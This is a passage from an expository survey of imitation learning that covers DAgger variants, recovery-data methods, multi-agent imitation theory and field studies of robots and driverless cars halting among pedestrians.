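A planning program can label any state instantly, but people find it difficult. A driver who turns a wheel that isn't connected to the car can't feel what each turn does. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that mixing the expert's actions with the learner's also makes the car seem to respond late, so the driver starts to overcorrect and the labels record those overcorrections. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, point out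 that nobody can specify a set of joint movements as fast as some robots' control loops need them. Later versions of DAgger therefore change who decides when the expert acts, and which states need labels.

SafeDAgger uses a second network to determine when the expert should take over. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained this network to predict whether the learner's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. Only the states where it predicts such a difference are labelled and added to the training data. They tested the method in a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 70,000 labelled states. Ordinary DAgger collected up to 390,000 states a round, and Zhang and Cho drew random samples from these to match the size of SafeDAgger's. After the third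 round, the policy trained with SafeDAgger drove perfectly on the test tracks, and it had improved much faster than the one trained with DAgger.

The simulator also contained traffic. When the first cloned policy was driving, the second network handed control to the expert 7.1 per cent of the time on an empty road and 10.8 per cent among other cars. The images it classified as unsafe mostly showed other cars or the start of a sharp bend. During training, each track had 40 other cars, which could change lane or brake for a slower car ahead. They were partners in a limited sense, because they responded to the learner's actions, but they all followed the same fixed rules as the expert and would have responded to any other driver in the same way.

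In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the expert watches the learner drive, takes full control when it gets into danger, and hands control back when the car is safe again. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. All the policies started with behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels, then had five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds as β, the expert's share of control, fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that worsening labels caused the instability.

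Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles for safety. Over the same amount of driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They caution that these numbers are too small to support strong conclusions.

The method depends on the expert noticing trouble in time, and it misses faults that never look dangerous. For example, a robot that always passes people slightly too closely might never alarm its supervisor enough to get corrected.

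In *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), only the expert acts during data collection. The method adds random noise to the expert's actions, as in the noisy demonstrations described earlier, but fits the noise to the learner's errors. It trains a policy on some demonstrations and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's. The pattern of these differences determines the direction of the noise in the next round, and an estimate of the final policy's error determines how much noise to add. The aim is for the expert to visit roughly the states that the learner will visit.

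On a simulated humanoid, this noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger ran during training received 80 per cent less reward than the expert. DART's computation was also up to three times faster than DAgger's. When four people taught a real robot to reach for objects in clutter, policies trained with DART did 62 per cent better on average than policies trained by behaviour cloning.

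Laskey and colleagues prove that suitable noise brings the expert's distribution closer to the learner's if the learner makes any errors. The proof assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, and they acknowledge that this may not hold for people. The learner can also end up further from the expert's path than the noise ever pushed the expert, because the noise pushes equally often in opposite directions while the learner may always drift the same way.

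*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) makes better use of the learner's requests for help. When the robot is uncertain, it shows its plan to a teacher before acting. If the plan is good, the teacher approves it and it becomes a demonstration. If the plan is wrong for the current instruction but right for another, the teacher can relabel it, so a plan to pick up the blue block instead of the red one becomes an example of picking up the blue block. Otherwise, the teacher demonstrates the right action. The program also uses the teacher's answers to estimate how often the robot is right at each level of uncertainty, and adjusts how uncertain the robot must be before it asks.

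This resembles the kind of repair in which a listener checks a guess with "You mean", except that the robot asks its teacher, who may not be the person it is interacting with. Luijkx and colleagues designed the method for choices that leave time for an answer, such as where to grasp an object. A robot about to bump into someone in a corridor would have to act before its teacher could reply.

| Method | Who or what decides when the expert acts | Does the learner act while data is collected? | What goes into the data |
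|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Chance, with probability β | Yes | The expert's action for every state |
| SafeDAgger | A network that predicts the learner's errors | Yes | The expert's actions in states judged unsafe |
| HG-DAgger | The human expert | Yes | The expert's actions during recoveries |
| DART | No decision, as the expert always acts | No | The expert's intended actions under added noise |
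| ASkDAgger | The learner's uncertainty and an adjustable threshold | Yes | Approved plans, relabelled plans and new demonstrations |

### Language models that learn from other language models

The labelling problem largely disappears when the expert is a program, as it is when one language model teaches another. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fix software bugs. In each turn, the model issues a command, such as a search or an edit, and receives the result. The state is the whole history of the task so far, so an early wrong edit can lead to states that a competent teacher would never have produced.

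The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a related model with 30 billion. At each turn, a random draw determined whether the student's or the teacher's command took effect, and the teacher's was chosen less often in later rounds. The teacher labelled every turn. Li and colleagues also tried a variant in which the student began each task and the teacher finished it. All the methods in the table used the same training tasks, and each score is the percentage of 466 separate test tasks that the student solved.

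| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Cloning the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In *on-policy distillation*, the student always acts alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each piece of text. This is close to DAgger with β at zero from the start. Early in training, weak students often got stuck and produced little that the teacher could usefully comment on. Here, the benefit of letting the expert take some steps outweighed the distortion it caused. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20 per cent of 100 test tasks with DAgger and 13 per cent with distillation.

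Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With cloning, the difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that covariate shift occurs and that DAgger reduces it.

With the smaller student, DAgger beat distillation by 3.9 points, or about 18 tasks. Some of that lead could be luck, but DAgger came first with both students. Because the students were small, the scores are better evidence about training methods than about what language-model agents can do. The tasks also had no partner. A program's tests give the same result whoever edited the code, so the teacher's advice about a state doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the student.

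### Making recovery data without a live expert

If the states around an expert's path are predictable enough, an engineer might generate the corrections instead of asking the expert for them. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) does this in part. The expert still takes over when the learner gets into trouble, but without any added noise. Afterwards, the program uses the recordings and a simulator to estimate how far the learner tends to stray. It then places the robot at imaginary positions around the expert's recorded path and calculates a smooth movement from each one back to the path.

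Wang and Kantor tested this on simulated robot arms that had to reach a goal through narrow spaces, with a path-planning program as the expert. On a flat, three-jointed arm, cloning succeeded 68.0 per cent of the time. HG-DAgger's success rate rose from 79.9 per cent after one round to 87.3 after five, and the calibrated method's rose from 82.0 to 89.3 with the same interventions. The calibrated method did about as well as the best fixed noise level, which an engineer could have found only by trying several.

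A lot of noise helped in the first round, when the policy was still poor, but by the fourth round less noise worked better. In a more realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever, HG-DAgger was no better than cloning, at about 58 per cent. The calibrated method reached 68.8 per cent after one round and 63.4 after two, but the margins of error were more than four points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

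Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, replace live correction with PARS, a method that uses only existing demonstrations. It works with policies that plan several steps at once (20 in their tests). During training, PARS changes the robot's reading of its own joint positions, usually by a few degrees, but leaves its information about the surroundings unchanged. The policy must then produce a plan whose last ten steps match the original demonstration. The first ten steps have no target, so the policy can take any route back to the demonstration.

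The usual way of adding noise to the input keeps the original target for all 20 steps, which mainly trains a policy to ignore the noise. PARS trains the policy to detect that it is in the wrong place and to identify where it should end up.

Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each task. PARS raised the average success rate of every kind by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points. A transformer policy improved from 57.4 to 67.7 per cent with PARS, but only to 59.3 per cent with ordinary input noise. When Park and Lee started the policies from places where earlier versions had strayed, four of the six policies planned movements that ended closer to the demonstrations. The other two still moved away, though less than before.

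The results probably overstate how well PARS performs somewhat, because Park and Lee chose its settings separately for each task and reported the best results. The comparison with ordinary noise is fairer, as they tuned that for each task too. Their answer to the question in the title is that a policy can learn some recovery without online interaction. They didn't compare PARS with DAgger, so whether a policy can learn as much this way as it would from an expert's live corrections remains open.

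In all 51 tasks, a single arm handles objects, for example by closing a jar, opening a fridge, stacking blocks or watering plants. None of the tasks includes a partner who responds. The policies also acted in one-second chunks, which is harmless when closing a jar but would make a robot slow to react to a pedestrian.

The method relies on the surroundings staying the same. If the arm had been three degrees further to the left, the jar would still have been in the same place, so the altered example describes a situation that could occur. An engineer could alter a corridor recording in the same way, by moving the robot 20 centimetres to the left and leaving the approaching woman on her recorded path. But she chose that path while watching the robot. If it had been further to the left, she might have stepped the other way, and the policy would then be learning to recover from an encounter that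 would never have happened.

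## When the other person responds to the learner

The woman in the altered corridor recording may have completely regular habits, such as always stepping towards the side with more room. If those habits stay the same, a robot can learn a great deal from unaltered recordings of her.

### A partner as part of the environment

A *Markov game* is a mathematical description of an encounter in which more than one participant acts. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that state s′ follows state s when the robot takes action a and the partner takes action b. If the partner always follows the same policy ν, the robot can average over her possible actions:

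P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand side depends only on the state and the robot's own action. Fixing one player's policy therefore turns the game into a single-agent problem, as *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the standard scheme can treat her steps like the roll of a ball. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), each player likewise learns separately, "seeing the other agents as a part of the environment".

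Suppose the learner reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, including its timing and anything else the partner can notice. It chooses each action with the same probability as the expert, so the partner responds with the same probabilities too. Every trajectory of T steps is therefore as likely with the learner as with the expert. The learner will get the kinds of responses recorded in the log, and the engineer doesn't need to know why people respond as they do.

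This argument still holds if the policy makes small copying errors. Since the problem now has a single agent, the earlier bounds apply. The extra cost is at most T²ε, and it grows only in proportion to T under the conditions Foster and colleagues identified. This may be why people liked the policy cloned from SCAND in simple encounters. It drove much as the human drivers had, and people probably responded to it in much the same way.

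### Three ways the argument can fail

The copy may be imperfect, which causes covariate shift. If a robot starts its sidestep a little late, the partner's habits have not changed, but the log contains few examples of how the partner responds in the resulting situations.

The partner may treat a machine differently from a person. Trautman, Ma and colleagues found this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* while preparing a robot to cross a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At first the robot had a camera about 90 centimetres above the floor and a laptop on top, which they hoped would show people that it was aware of its surroundings. Diners barely noticed it, especially when there were more than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers then built it out to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat, and people responded well. Even a robot that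 moved exactly like a pedestrian would have met different responses depending on its appearance.

The partner may also change with experience. Suppose an office worker meets the same delivery robot every morning. In the first week she steps aside for it. After a month she has noticed that it always stops, so she walks straight at it. The formula above no longer holds because the robot's own behaviour is changing ν, so even a log of this robot with this worker would go out of date.

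More accurate copying helps only with the first problem. If the partner responds differently to the learner than to the expert, even a perfect copy of the expert may be the wrong policy, because the expert's actions suited the responses the expert received.

### The corridor in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has a log of 1,000 passings, and in 10 of them both people step the same way. The cloned policy moves slightly late, so its partners have less warning of which side it will take. When it meets 1,000 people, it ends up in a clash with 200 of them. Clashes are 20 times as common for the learner as they were in the log:

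(200 / 1,000) ÷ (10 / 1,000) = 20

Suppose the policy handles every ordinary passing correctly but does the wrong thing in 30 per cent of clashes. It makes a mistake in only 3 of 1,000 passings when tested on the recordings, but in 60 of 1,000 when tested among people. The policy handles each kind of situation equally well in both tests, and its error rate rises only because clashes are more common among people.

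The log also contains few examples of these situations. It has only 10 clashes, and the engineer would need to record about 20,000 passings to collect 200. A log of only 100 passings has a 37 per cent chance of containing no clashes. Recording more passings would fix that, unless the experts are so skilful that they never clash.

The 200 clashes could also occur if the robot moves exactly on time but people hesitate because they have never met a robot before. The ratio is again 20, so counting clashes alone could not distinguish the two cases. Correcting the robot's timing would bring the number of clashes back to 10 in the first case but would not reduce it in the second.

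### A perfect copy that still leaves a gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, studied what can happen when other participants can depart from the behaviour in the log. The learner is a mediator that recommends an action to each of several agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers, and the agents may follow or ignore the recommendations. The expert it imitates might be an earlier version of the app.

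Let V_i(σ) be the total reward that agent i can expect if everyone follows the recommendations of policy σ, and let σ_E be the expert's policy. The *value gap* measures how much worse off an agent could be with the learner than with the expert:

value gap = max_i [V_i(σ_E) − V_i(σ)]

The *regret* of a policy is the most that any one agent could gain by departing from its recommendations while the others follow them. If φ_i stands for agent i's way of departing, then:

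R(σ) = max_i max_φ [V_i(σ, φ_i) − V_i(σ)]

regret gap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

With one agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal. Tang and colleagues prove that with several agents, a learner can match the expert's visited states and actions exactly, which makes the value gap zero, and still have a regret gap of order T.

The proof uses a game for two agents who always receive the same reward. The expert recommends action 1 to both at the start, which leads them down a path with no reward. If the first agent takes action 2 instead, they reach a state that never appears in the expert's demonstrations. The expert would recommend action 3 to both there, and neither agent could gain by deviating. The learner, trained only on those demonstrations, recommends action 1. If the first agent then takes action 2 again, the pair reach a path with a reward of 1 at almost every step, for a total of T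 − 2. The regret is therefore zero with the expert and T − 2 with the learner, or 98 when T = 100.

Because the agents in the game share their rewards, the departure that counts as the learner's failure makes both of them better off. The proof shows that perfect imitation on the usual path doesn't limit what may happen off it, but it doesn't show that anyone is harmed.

Tang and colleagues also show that the gap can be closed if the expert visits every state. When each state makes up at least a fraction β of the expert's time, cloning has a regret gap of at most the order of εuT/β, where u is again recoverability, now calculated for the case where one agent may depart from the recommendations. If the rarest state takes up 1 per cent of the expert's time, the factor 1/β is 100.

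Their algorithm MALICE removes this factor. It extends the reweighting that Spencer and colleagues proposed for a single agent by running the learner with each possible departure to find which recordings should count for more. In the corridor example, each logged clash would count 20 times. This gives clashes more influence on the policy, but the learner still has only 10 of them to learn from, and reweighting cannot help if the log contains none.

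BLADES, the paper's other algorithm, extends DAgger to several agents. It also runs the learner with every possible departure, but then asks the expert what to recommend in the resulting states, so the expert's demonstrations don't need to cover them. Both algorithms reduce the regret gap to the order of εuT.

Practice isn't enough if the learner can't consult an expert. Tang and colleagues analysed a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the learner acts and adjusts its behaviour until its trajectories resemble the expert's. For a single agent, this avoids compounding errors. For several agents, its guarantee on the regret gap is no better than cloning's, because seeing the consequences of a departure doesn't show the learner how the expert would have responded.

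Tang and colleagues designed MALICE and BLADES to prove what is possible and left practical versions to later work. Practical versions are difficult because there are so many possible departures. A departure specifies what an agent will do for every combination of state and recommendation, so with 10 states and three actions, there are 3³⁰ departures, or about 200 trillion.

### A game with three states

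Freihaut and colleagues asked how much expert data a learner needs. They mainly studied *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Their experts play a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The learner has to produce policies for both players, and its *Nash gap* is the sum of what each player could gain by exploiting the other's learned policy.

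Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, illustrate the difficulty with a three-state game. Both players start in state 1, where player 2 alone determines the next state. One action leads to state 2, where nobody wins anything, and the other leads to state 3, where they play a version of Matching Pennies. In the ordinary game, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. This version favours player 1, who comes out ahead by mixing heads and tails in the right proportions.

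Entering state 3 against an expert is a mistake, so player 2 never does it. The log therefore contains only states 1 and 2, however long it is. A learner that copies player 1 cannot learn from the log the right mixture of heads and tails for state 3. If the learner would show heads too often in state 3, player 2 can enter it, show tails and win.

The *concentrability coefficient* measures how exposed a learner is to this. It is the largest ratio, across all states, between how often a state would occur if one player exploited the learner's policy and how often it occurs in the log. States that are rare in the log are harmless if exploiting the learner doesn't lead to them, but a single state that is common under exploitation and absent from the log makes the coefficient infinite.

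The corridor ratio of 20 is the same kind of number, but it describes ordinary partners rather than ones looking for a weakness. The strictest version, C_max, covers the best response to any policy the learner might have learned. In the three-state game, C_max is infinite because of state 3. A narrower coefficient that covers only the best responses to the expert stays finite, so it does not reveal the problem at state 3.

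If ε now stands for the Nash gap that the engineer is willing to accept, the main results are:

- For any method that uses only a log, there are games in which it needs at least the order of C_max/ε² samples.
- Behaviour cloning needs at most the order of C_max²/ε² samples, with further factors for the size and length of the game.
- If C_max is infinite, there are games in which the expected Nash gap is at least (T − 1)/60, however much data the log contains.

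Ignoring constants, raising the coefficient from 1 to 20 means cloning may need between 20 and 400 times as much data in the hardest games. The third result gives a gap of at least 1.65 when T = 100. That is small compared with the 100 points a player could win or lose over the episode, but it grows with T, and more recordings can't reduce it.

These results are partly a defence of cloning. Its data requirement depends on ε in the same way as the lower bound, so no method using the same log could improve that dependence in the worst case, and any improvement would have to come from different data.

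Knowing the rules of the game doesn't solve the problem either. In Tang and colleagues' game, a learner who knew where each action led could steer back to a state from the demonstrations. In their earlier paper, Freihaut and colleagues constructed a game in which this is impossible, so the learner may know exactly where every action leads and still not know what the expert would do.

### What asking the expert adds

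An expert who can answer questions removes the dependence on the coefficient. MURMAIL, from the earlier paper by Freihaut and colleagues, does this by training an opponent with a reward for reaching states where the learner's policy differs most from the expert's. The expert then shows what to do in those states, the learner improves, and the opponent looks for new ones. MURMAIL avoids BLADES's enormous list of departures, but the number of questions grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the Nash gap takes 256 times as many.

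MAIL-WARM, from the later paper, reduces this to 1/ε², so halving the gap takes only four times as many questions. In a warm-up, the expert plays one side and an explorer plays the other, learning to reach every state it can at each time step. MAIL-WARM then runs a random selection of these exploring policies against the expert and records the expert's actions. It repeats this with the roles reversed, then trains a policy for each side by ordinary behaviour cloning.

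In a corridor, this would be like asking one person to approach a skilled walker in every way they could think of, such as drifting, arriving late or stopping suddenly, and recording how the walker responded. Zhang and colleagues used noise to push the expert off the usual path, whereas here the partner does so, and the recordings show how the expert recovers from another person's unexpected behaviour.

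| Method | Asks the expert during training? | Where its information about unusual situations comes from | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | The log alone | Data needed grows with the coefficient |
| MALICE | No | Log entries with extra weight | The log must cover every state, and computation is exponential |
| BLADES | Yes | Every possible departure | Computation is exponential |
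| MURMAIL | Yes | An opponent that looks for disagreements with the expert | Questions grow as 1/ε⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Yes | An explorer that tries to reach every state | Questions grow as 1/ε² |

Freihaut and colleagues tested three of these methods on a grid of nine squares, where two players race to a goal in the corner. The first to arrive gets 1 point and the other loses 1. The game has only 72 states, one for each pair of positions. The cloned policies' Nash gap stayed the same however much data they had, while MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM steadily reduced theirs. MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions than MURMAIL.

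The researchers also trained cloning on a more varied log that mixed several equilibria. The gap was smaller but still did not shrink with more data. Mixing is safe in a zero-sum game, where any mixture of equilibria is also an equilibrium, but it would be a bad idea in a corridor, where passing on the left and passing on the right are both good conventions. A robot trained on equal amounts of each might choose a side at random, and would then choose the wrong side about half the time when it met people who follow the local convention.

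In the earlier paper's experiments, cloning could still be more efficient than MURMAIL when the log covered the important states, because cloning's data requirement grows as 1/ε² and MURMAIL's grows as 1/ε⁸. A large log of varied encounters may therefore be more useful than a few expert answers.

### When a log is enough

Two papers from 2026 look for conditions under which cloning is safe. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that a learner has no Nash gap if it exactly matches the expert's states and actions and the expert visits every state. Both conditions matter, and matching the states alone is not enough. In one of the paper's games, two players share their rewards, and a learned policy visits every state exactly as often as the expert does. But one player always takes the wrong action, so the players lose an average of 1 point per step instead of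 gaining two-thirds of a point.

Exact matching is unrealistic, so they also consider small errors. If each expert's policy is *dominant*, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do, the Nash gap is at most:

2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of players and ε measures the cloning error on the expert's states. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) roughly corresponds to T. This is the familiar quadratic growth, but the log doesn't have to cover every state. A learner doesn't need to know how others will depart from the usual path if the right action never depends on it.

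Passing in a corridor is nearly the opposite case. A step to the right is good if the other person keeps going or moves to their own right, and bad if they move to their left. Bergerault and colleagues extend their bound to such games by adding a term, δ(ε), for how much a player's best response can change when the others' behaviour changes slightly:

Nash gap ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1 − γ)²

If best responses change gradually, the extra term is small. But when two people are walking directly at each other, a lean of a few centimetres can switch the best response from one side to the other, so the guarantee is weak in the situation that leads to clashes. Once one person has clearly chosen a side, small errors no longer matter much.

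Bergerault and colleagues show that it is hard in general to calculate how exploitable a policy is from its error on held-out recordings. Even finding the smallest Nash gap consistent with a given error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch, and this remains true when all the rules and rewards are known.

The results on concentrability treat each state as unrelated to all the others, so a robot that had dealt with a clash beside a window would have learned nothing about a clash beside a door. Neural networks, however, generalise between similar states. Viano and colleagues describe each state by a set of *features*, and replace the ratio of states with a measure of how well the features in the log cover those that a partner could bring about. The new coefficient can be small even when some states never appear in the log, provided that similar ones do.

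They returned to the nine-square race and trained cloned policies with three descriptions of it. The first gave each state and action its own label, and the second described similarities between the players' relative positions. With both, the cloned policies fitted the training data perfectly, but their Nash gap stayed large. The third used features from a linear neural network, and the gap fell to zero, so the log contained enough information for a learner with the right description.

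It is difficult to find a description whose features group situations that call for the same action and separate those that don't. If all situations had the same features, the log would cover everything, but the policy would have to treat a clash and an empty corridor alike.

In larger games, asking the expert still made a big difference. Viano and colleagues trained neural networks on noughts and crosses and on Connect4, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. A perfect program served as the expert. In noughts and crosses, cloning failed to close the Nash gap and the version with expert queries succeeded. In Connect4, the researchers measured how often the learned first player won:

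| Opponent | Cloning | With expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the learned policy | 0 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Perfect program with a little noise | 0 per cent | 32 per cent |
| Perfect program with moderate noise | 21 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Perfect program with the most noise | 54 per cent | 97 per cent |

The first player can always win Connect4 with perfect play, so even the better policy was far from the expert. The opponent in the last row is the most relevant to everyday encounters. It made frequent mistakes without searching for weaknesses, and those mistakes were enough to take the cloned policy into positions it couldn't handle.

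### Pedestrians are not opponents

A woman walking towards a robot and the robot itself both benefit from passing smoothly, so their interaction is not a zero-sum game. She is also unlikely to work out which approach would confuse the robot most. The theorems allow for a partner who does exactly that, so they show what a log cannot guarantee, but they don't predict how often a robot will fail.

These failures also occur when the participants share rewards, as they do in Tang and colleagues' game and one of Bergerault and colleagues' games. In each case, the other participants can reach situations in which the log doesn't show what the expert would do. A pedestrian can do this by accident, for example by stopping suddenly to answer her phone, or for her own convenience, as the office worker did when she learned that the robot would stop.

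Cooperation from the other person makes the robot's mistakes less serious, but does less to change which situations the log covers. In the invented corridor example, the robot mishandled 60 clashes in 1,000 passings. If the partner resolves nine in ten of these by waiting or waving the robot through, six remain, and those would still be hard to learn from a log.

Trautman and Krause (2010) showed in *Unfreezing the robot* that expecting no help from anyone, though cautious, causes a failure of its own, which they called the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

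One cause is growing uncertainty. When a planner predicts each person separately, its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, until the places where somebody might be cover the whole room. Trautman and Krause argue that predicting each person more accurately doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide faces a group of people with gaps of 40 centimetres between them. Even a perfect prediction of where each person would walk in the robot's absence would show no path through. People get through such groups because the others make room as they approach. Trautman and Krause call this *joint collision avoidance*, and *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, illustrates it with a robot that proceeds through people who are at first too close together.

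A planner that freezes treats people as part of the environment, but it models their movement as independent of the robot's actions. This misapplies the partner-as-environment argument, in which the environment includes the partner's responses to those actions.

For the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues built a planner that predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, each giving some paths a higher probability than others. It then multiplies these probabilities by a factor for every pair at every moment:

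1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

d is the distance between the two, h controls the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strictly the planner applies it. When the two are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has little effect. If α is 1 and their paths meet, the factor is 0, which rules out that combination of paths. In the most probable combination, the robot and a person often each move a little. The robot takes the first step of its path in that combination, observes what people do, and calculates again.

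The researchers built much of this planner from recorded tracks of diners, which they used to learn how people move, where they tend to stop and how long they take to walk between those places. But they wrote the rule for cooperation by hand.

In 488 runs over about three months, the robot had to travel six metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. At nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Another, which mainly reacted to nearby obstacles, failed above 0.55 people per square metre. A simpler version of the cooperative planner, which assumed that each person had a single known destination, was less than half as likely to behave unsafely as the non-cooperative one.

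This is good evidence that a robot in a dense crowd should plan for people to adjust to it, but weaker evidence about unaccompanied robots. An operator stayed within a few metres for safety, which the researchers acknowledge probably influenced the crowd, although they kept conditions as similar as they could for every planner. Signs at the doors also warned people that there was a robot inside.

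A model can also learn the rule for cooperation from a log. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, argue that hand-written rules based on how close people are can capture only simple interactions. They instead used recordings of pedestrians to learn how people's paths in a crowd depend on one another. Their model can therefore include how people make room for each other, which predicting each person's path separately leaves out.

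A robot that uses such a model has to assume that people will make as much room for it as they do for each other. If the model predicts too little cooperation, the robot may freeze, and recordings of it standing still won't show whether people would have moved. If the model predicts too much, the robot may drive towards a gap that nobody will open. The cafeteria robot in its first costume would have had this second problem, because most of the diners didn't notice it.

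## What happens when robots and driverless cars meet people

The cafeteria robot had an operator a few metres away and signs on the doors to warn people. Delivery robots, cleaning robots and driverless taxis now meet the public with much less preparation. Barry Brown, a professor of human-computer interaction, and other EMCA researchers have studied videos of these meetings, especially moments when something goes wrong. Garfinkel had to stage disruptions to find out what people expect of each other, but a robot that stops suddenly in a busy hall causes a disruption that no researcher had to stage.

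### Three sets of recordings

Companies keep the performance of their self-driving cars secret, so Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen used YouTube videos for their 2023 study *The Halting Problem*. Enthusiasts had recorded the videos from the back seat while testing the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

Reeves and colleagues followed food-delivery robots made by Starship Technologies. Two researchers, each with a camera, waited near where the robots parked. They also ordered food so they could film whole journeys.

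In the most recent study, *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) accompanied two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, at a large European airport. An airport suited the study because most encounters there are one-offs, so travellers must rely on general expectations instead of experience with a particular machine. They watched all their video and picked out moments that went wrong, went especially smoothly, or seemed unusual or typical. They discussed these as a group, then transcribed shorter clips moment by moment.

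| Machines | Place | Recordings | What the researchers analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Public roads | 18 hours from 70 YouTube videos | Selected sequences, in depth |
| Delivery robots | Milton Keynes and Northampton | About 6 hours over three days in 2022 and 2023 | Selected close encounters with pedestrians |
| Cleaning robots | Three public areas of an airport | 6 hours | 40 fragments, then 22 shorter clips in transcript |

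### The halting problem

In one of the YouTube videos, a family of four is waiting to cross a residential street in the United States, at a spot with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car approaches and slows down, and the two adults wave it on. Instead, the car stops right next to them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but then the car moves off again and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that it is a self-driving car.

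Drivers can slow down to offer to let someone cross, and the adults waved to decline. A long stop after that looks like a driver insisting. The family accepted what they reasonably understood as an offer and stepped into the road, but then the car moved again. Slowing and stopping for pedestrians are both sensible, but the order and timing of the actions caused the trouble, as when two people in a corridor step the same way.

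Brown and his co-authors call this pattern the halting problem, which is unrelated to the computer science theorem of the same name. A machine stops, and the people nearby can't tell why it stopped or for whom. It may be giving way or stuck. If they wait, nobody moves, but if they go, the machine may start at the same moment and everyone stops again. The freezing robot problem is about why a planner finds no safe way forward, whereas the halting problem is about how people respond once a machine has stopped.

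Brown and colleagues filmed a cleaning robot getting in people's way at an airport. A couple and, separately, a mother with her child were walking across a hall towards the robot. The researchers think it would probably have been out of the way in time if it had kept going, but it halted directly in their path. Both groups stopped too. When the robot hadn't moved after a few seconds, they began to walk round it, one group on each side. The robot then started again and moved into the new path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past, and the robot turned slightly towards them as they went.

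The mother detoured because the robot had stopped, and her detour made sense only as long as the robot stayed where it was. Pedestrians normally adjust their own course when another person changes theirs, but the robot's next movement was the opposite of what her detour required.

A robot's stop can also mislead someone who did not cause it. At the entrance to a shopping centre, Reeves and colleagues filmed one pedestrian walking quickly across a delivery robot's path, which probably caused it to brake hard. A second pedestrian, who had already stopped to let the robot pass, took the braking as an offer to go first, although as far as anyone could tell the robot had no program for making such offers. This person hesitated briefly and set off. The robot then started again and turned towards the second pedestrian, who hurried clear.

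In a log of positions, all these stops look alike because the speed falls to zero and later rises again. Brown and colleagues point out that a movement can mean something different if it comes even a second later, because it then follows another person's move instead of preceding it. A learner therefore needs to reproduce when an expert starts to slow and how decisively the expert moves off, as well as the stop itself.

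Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, reports that stopping was the cars' most common behaviour in unusual situations. Some of these situations were fairly ordinary, such as a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a junction. He attributes the stops to the software's simplified picture of the world. The software classes everyone as a pedestrian, whether they are marching in a demonstration or running for a bus, and when it has no suitable response it stops the car, which its designers assume is safe.

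Stopping is often safe, and a car that is unsure whether someone is about to step out should probably slow down. Brown objects that a stop also blocks the road, sometimes in front of a fire engine, and that other people read meaning into it whether or not any was intended. He and other colleagues have suggested designing a car's movements so that people can understand them. They list five elements (gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping) that a car could combine to make an offer, accept one or show urgency.

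### Who makes room for whom

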